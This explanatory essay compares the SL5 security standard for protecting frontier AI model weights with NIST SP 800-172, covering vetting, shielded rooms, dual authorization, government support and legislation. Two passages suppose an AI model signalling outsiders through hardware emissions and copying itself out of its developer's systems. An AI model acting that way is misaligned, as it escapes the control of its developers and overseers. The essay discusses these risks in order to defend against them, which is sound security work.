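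The enclaves also run only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't write and run code interactively inside them. An attacker who controls the server might still run approved operations in an order that leaks data. Firmware that accepts only approved sequences might prevent this, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether it is practical for normal AI workloads.

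The SL5 standard requires encrypted links between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. SP 800-172 also recommends diverse components, based on the same control, but doesn't specify how to arrange them. A thief has to defeat both encryption devices when they are in series, but can choose which server to attack when different brands run side by side.

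### Insiders

The SL5 standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a detailed background form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. SP 800-172 itself doesn't specify these details.

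The access agreements are also stricter than NIST's. From the third level up, staff have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on outside jobs. The fourth level also requires them to give notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions after they leave the company. Under these rules, Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, would have had to declare his jobs with Chinese companies or lie about them.

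These are differences in degree, and private vetting has the same limits here as under SP 800-172. Thiergart and colleagues say their program is the closest that private companies can feasibly come to government clearances. They say companies may need government help, or even new laws, to vet people well enough to counter an OC5 attacker.

The rule for entering protected rooms seems hard to apply as written. Every terminal connected to the SL5 Network must be in a "Red Zone", where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only people with the highest clearance, the fifth level, may enter without a continuous escort. But that level is for the few custodians of the weights. A developer with hundreds of researchers on the network would have to escort most of them or give many more people the highest clearance, which would make it less selective.

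### Close access

The SL5 standard goes well beyond the alarms and equipment controls in NIST's draft, and borrows much from ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules for their most sensitive rooms. Red Zones must have soundproof walls, shielding against radio signals and interlocking doors that stop people from following one another in. The standard bans all wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these zones, and allows windows only where safety codes require them.

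Some of these measures would defeat known Russian methods. The GRU relied on Wi-Fi both when it operated from a car in The Hague and when it later attacked through neighboring offices, and a Red Zone has no Wi-Fi. The ban on microphones would cover a recorder like the one found at OpenAI, but someone would still have to look for it.

Racks that process covered models also need their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels for frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. That reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. One reason for the extra layer is that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with somebody outside. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

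The SL5 standard's alarm requirements differ from those in NIST's draft mainly in degree. SL5 requires guards to respond within 5 minutes if protected material is left out and within 15 if it is locked away, while NIST's draft does not set a response time.

A government official normally approves an ICD 705 room. Under version 0.1, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approves it instead, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether that provides meaningful assurance. Either one has an incentive to approve the room if their employer needs it soon.

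### Dual authorization in both standards

Dual authorization shows how far the same NIST control can lead in two directions. Its wording is nearly identical in the two documents, and both leave a blank for the actions that need two people:

| | SP 800-172 Revision 3 draft (03.01.01E) | SL5 standard (AC-3(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills in the blank | The agency, or the contractor if no agency has done so | The developer |
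| What the blank should cover | Privileged commands or other actions that may affect CUI | Mainly operations on covered models and the keys that protect them |
| Who approves | Any two authorized people | For operations on weights, at least one custodian from the highest sensitivity level |
| How to enforce it | Not specified | Divide a cryptographic secret between people, or use software that requires several approvals |
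| How to reduce collusion | Consider rotating the duty | The same NIST advice |

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model's weights to a drive. NIST SP 800-172 leaves a blank for the actions that need a second person's approval. If the blank covers only changes to user accounts, the engineer needs no second approval. If it covers copying weights, a colleague has to approve the copy, but an intruder who took over the approval software might be able to skip that step.

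Under the SL5 standard, a custodian would have to take part. If the company has also split the decryption key between the two people, taking over the approval software isn't enough to decrypt the weights, because neither half of the key works alone. If the company uses only approval software, its protection is close to that of a contractor who chose well when filling in the blank NIST leaves.

The custodian rule also gives a foreign intelligence service a short list of people to recruit, though picking the custodian for each request at random would reduce this risk.

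### What version 0.1 leaves for later

Later revisions will add the remaining controls SL5 needs. They will start from Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security rules for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret.

They will probably also deal more directly with AI models that act against their developers, for example by copying themselves out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider and note that many defenses against states would also work against it.

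Closing some gaps depends on research that may not succeed. The standard requires developers to screen all incoming data for content that could corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues say current methods are not good enough against a sophisticated adversary. They also don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a top-tier state. Enclaves therefore have to exchange large files on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

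Other open questions are legal or practical. California and Illinois restrict how employers can monitor staff, and the task force has not settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens.

### A national sprint

In 2025, Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed that the US government do much of this preparation over two to three years. Nevo led RAND's study of model weights. The White House would coordinate the work, which falls into five areas:

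- **Software:** The NSA and CISA would help developers audit their code, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund tools that rewrite insecure programs and prove properties of others.
- **Hardware:** The government would share anti-tamper technology that it has sometimes withheld, map the supply chain down to shipping routes, and perhaps stockpile critical components.
- **Personnel:** Agencies would design screening for AI staff, possibly with exemptions from employment law like those for nuclear plants.
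- **Facilities:** The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would test small secure data centers and then build full-size ones, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
- **Operations:** The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter to test them, and intelligence agencies would collect and share information on threats.

Nevo argues that companies won't pay for this themselves because they bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits would be unaffected.

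### What US law requires

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 is the closest thing in US law to a security standard for frontier AI. It requires the Pentagon to build an AI security framework on NIST's standards and CMMC. According to AGORA's copy, the framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The Pentagon must then write the framework's requirements into its contracting rules.

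The framework's top level provides protection similar to that of national security systems and is closer to the SL5 standard than to SP 800-172. The complete SL5 overlay will incorporate CNSSI 1253, the government's instruction on choosing controls for those systems.

The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the framework could end up much weaker than the SL5 standard. If the framework took as long as CMMC did by Crowell's account, it would be ready in late 2031, two or three years after the task force's target.

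Supporters expect the law to influence products before then. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues that it gives vendors a market incentive to build in security from the start. This seems plausible for companies that want Pentagon contracts, but a developer can avoid the requirements by not selling to the Pentagon.

Other federal efforts are less demanding. Section 1512 of the same act requires a Pentagon policy on AI security and a review of how well the department protects its own AI. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported in August 2026 that the findings were due at the end of that month. NIST is writing its own overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems, but describes them as an optional starting point for organizations that use or develop AI. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed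 that the next defense act include a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Whether to start now

The best argument for starting now is that some of the work can't be hurried. If a developer discovers in 2028 that its new model is a top target, it can't redesign the chips it has already bought. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, so even their schedule could be too slow.

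The main drawback is slower research, because scientists who can't use the internet, write code next to the weights or train across several sites will get less done. Nevo replies that the country should develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, which in itself slows nobody down. This reply works well for chip features, which a company can leave switched off, but less well for buildings, because somebody has to pay for a shielded data center whether or not it is used. Using the tools later may also be hard, because a developer would have to accept the slowdown just when its model had become most valuable and its competitors were closest.

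Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by allowing experiments with unreviewed code in confined environments outside the enclaves. Nobody has shown how well a large research team could work this way.

A second objection is that nobody can test a defense against a real top-tier attacker, so a company might spend billions of dollars and still be wrong about its security. The best available answer is Nevo's proposal that American agencies attack companies' defenses every quarter. These tests would show how those agencies might get in, but not necessarily how China's would. They would also be awkward for the NSA. Nevo wants companies to fix serious findings quickly, so each zero-day used in a test would stop working against that company and perhaps against foreign targets.

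Some parts of the SL5 standard are easier to test because testing them doesn't require imitating a foreign intelligence service. An engineer can measure how much data a cable carries or how much signal escapes from a rack. These measurements are better evidence than a company's statement that it complies, though they can't prove that the whole system is secure.

Government help is a harder problem because a company can't simply buy it. The NSA's best encryption devices and a program of trusted chip factories are generally open only to the government and its contractors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also concludes that companies at SL5, and at the high end of SL4, may need support from their country's intelligence and security agencies. Supporters of SL5 mostly agree, and argue that the government should therefore act. Until Congress or an agency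 commits to that help, a developer can't plan on it, but it can still make progress on chips, buildings and limits on outgoing data.

Others would fund simpler measures first. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank ways to improve AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights ranked eighth. The top two for cost-effectiveness were a shared library of security resources and specifications for top-tier red-teaming, neither of which requires a new building or chip.

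The rankings are useful but not independent of the SL5 effort. Nevo is also a senior author of the rankings paper, and several of its other authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations, and gave the paper's outside reviewers the same disclosure.

There is a strong case for doing the enhanced requirements first, because weak passwords and careless contractors are problems today, but a company needn't postpone everything in the SL5 standard. Within weeks, it can require two approvals for copying weights, and the nine controls the standards share would count toward both. Meanwhile, it can ask its chip supplier for memory isolation in the next design and build one small enclave for its most capable unreleased model. The enclave would cost far less than a full SL5 data center, and the company would learn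 how much research its staff can do inside one before it has to move everybody in.
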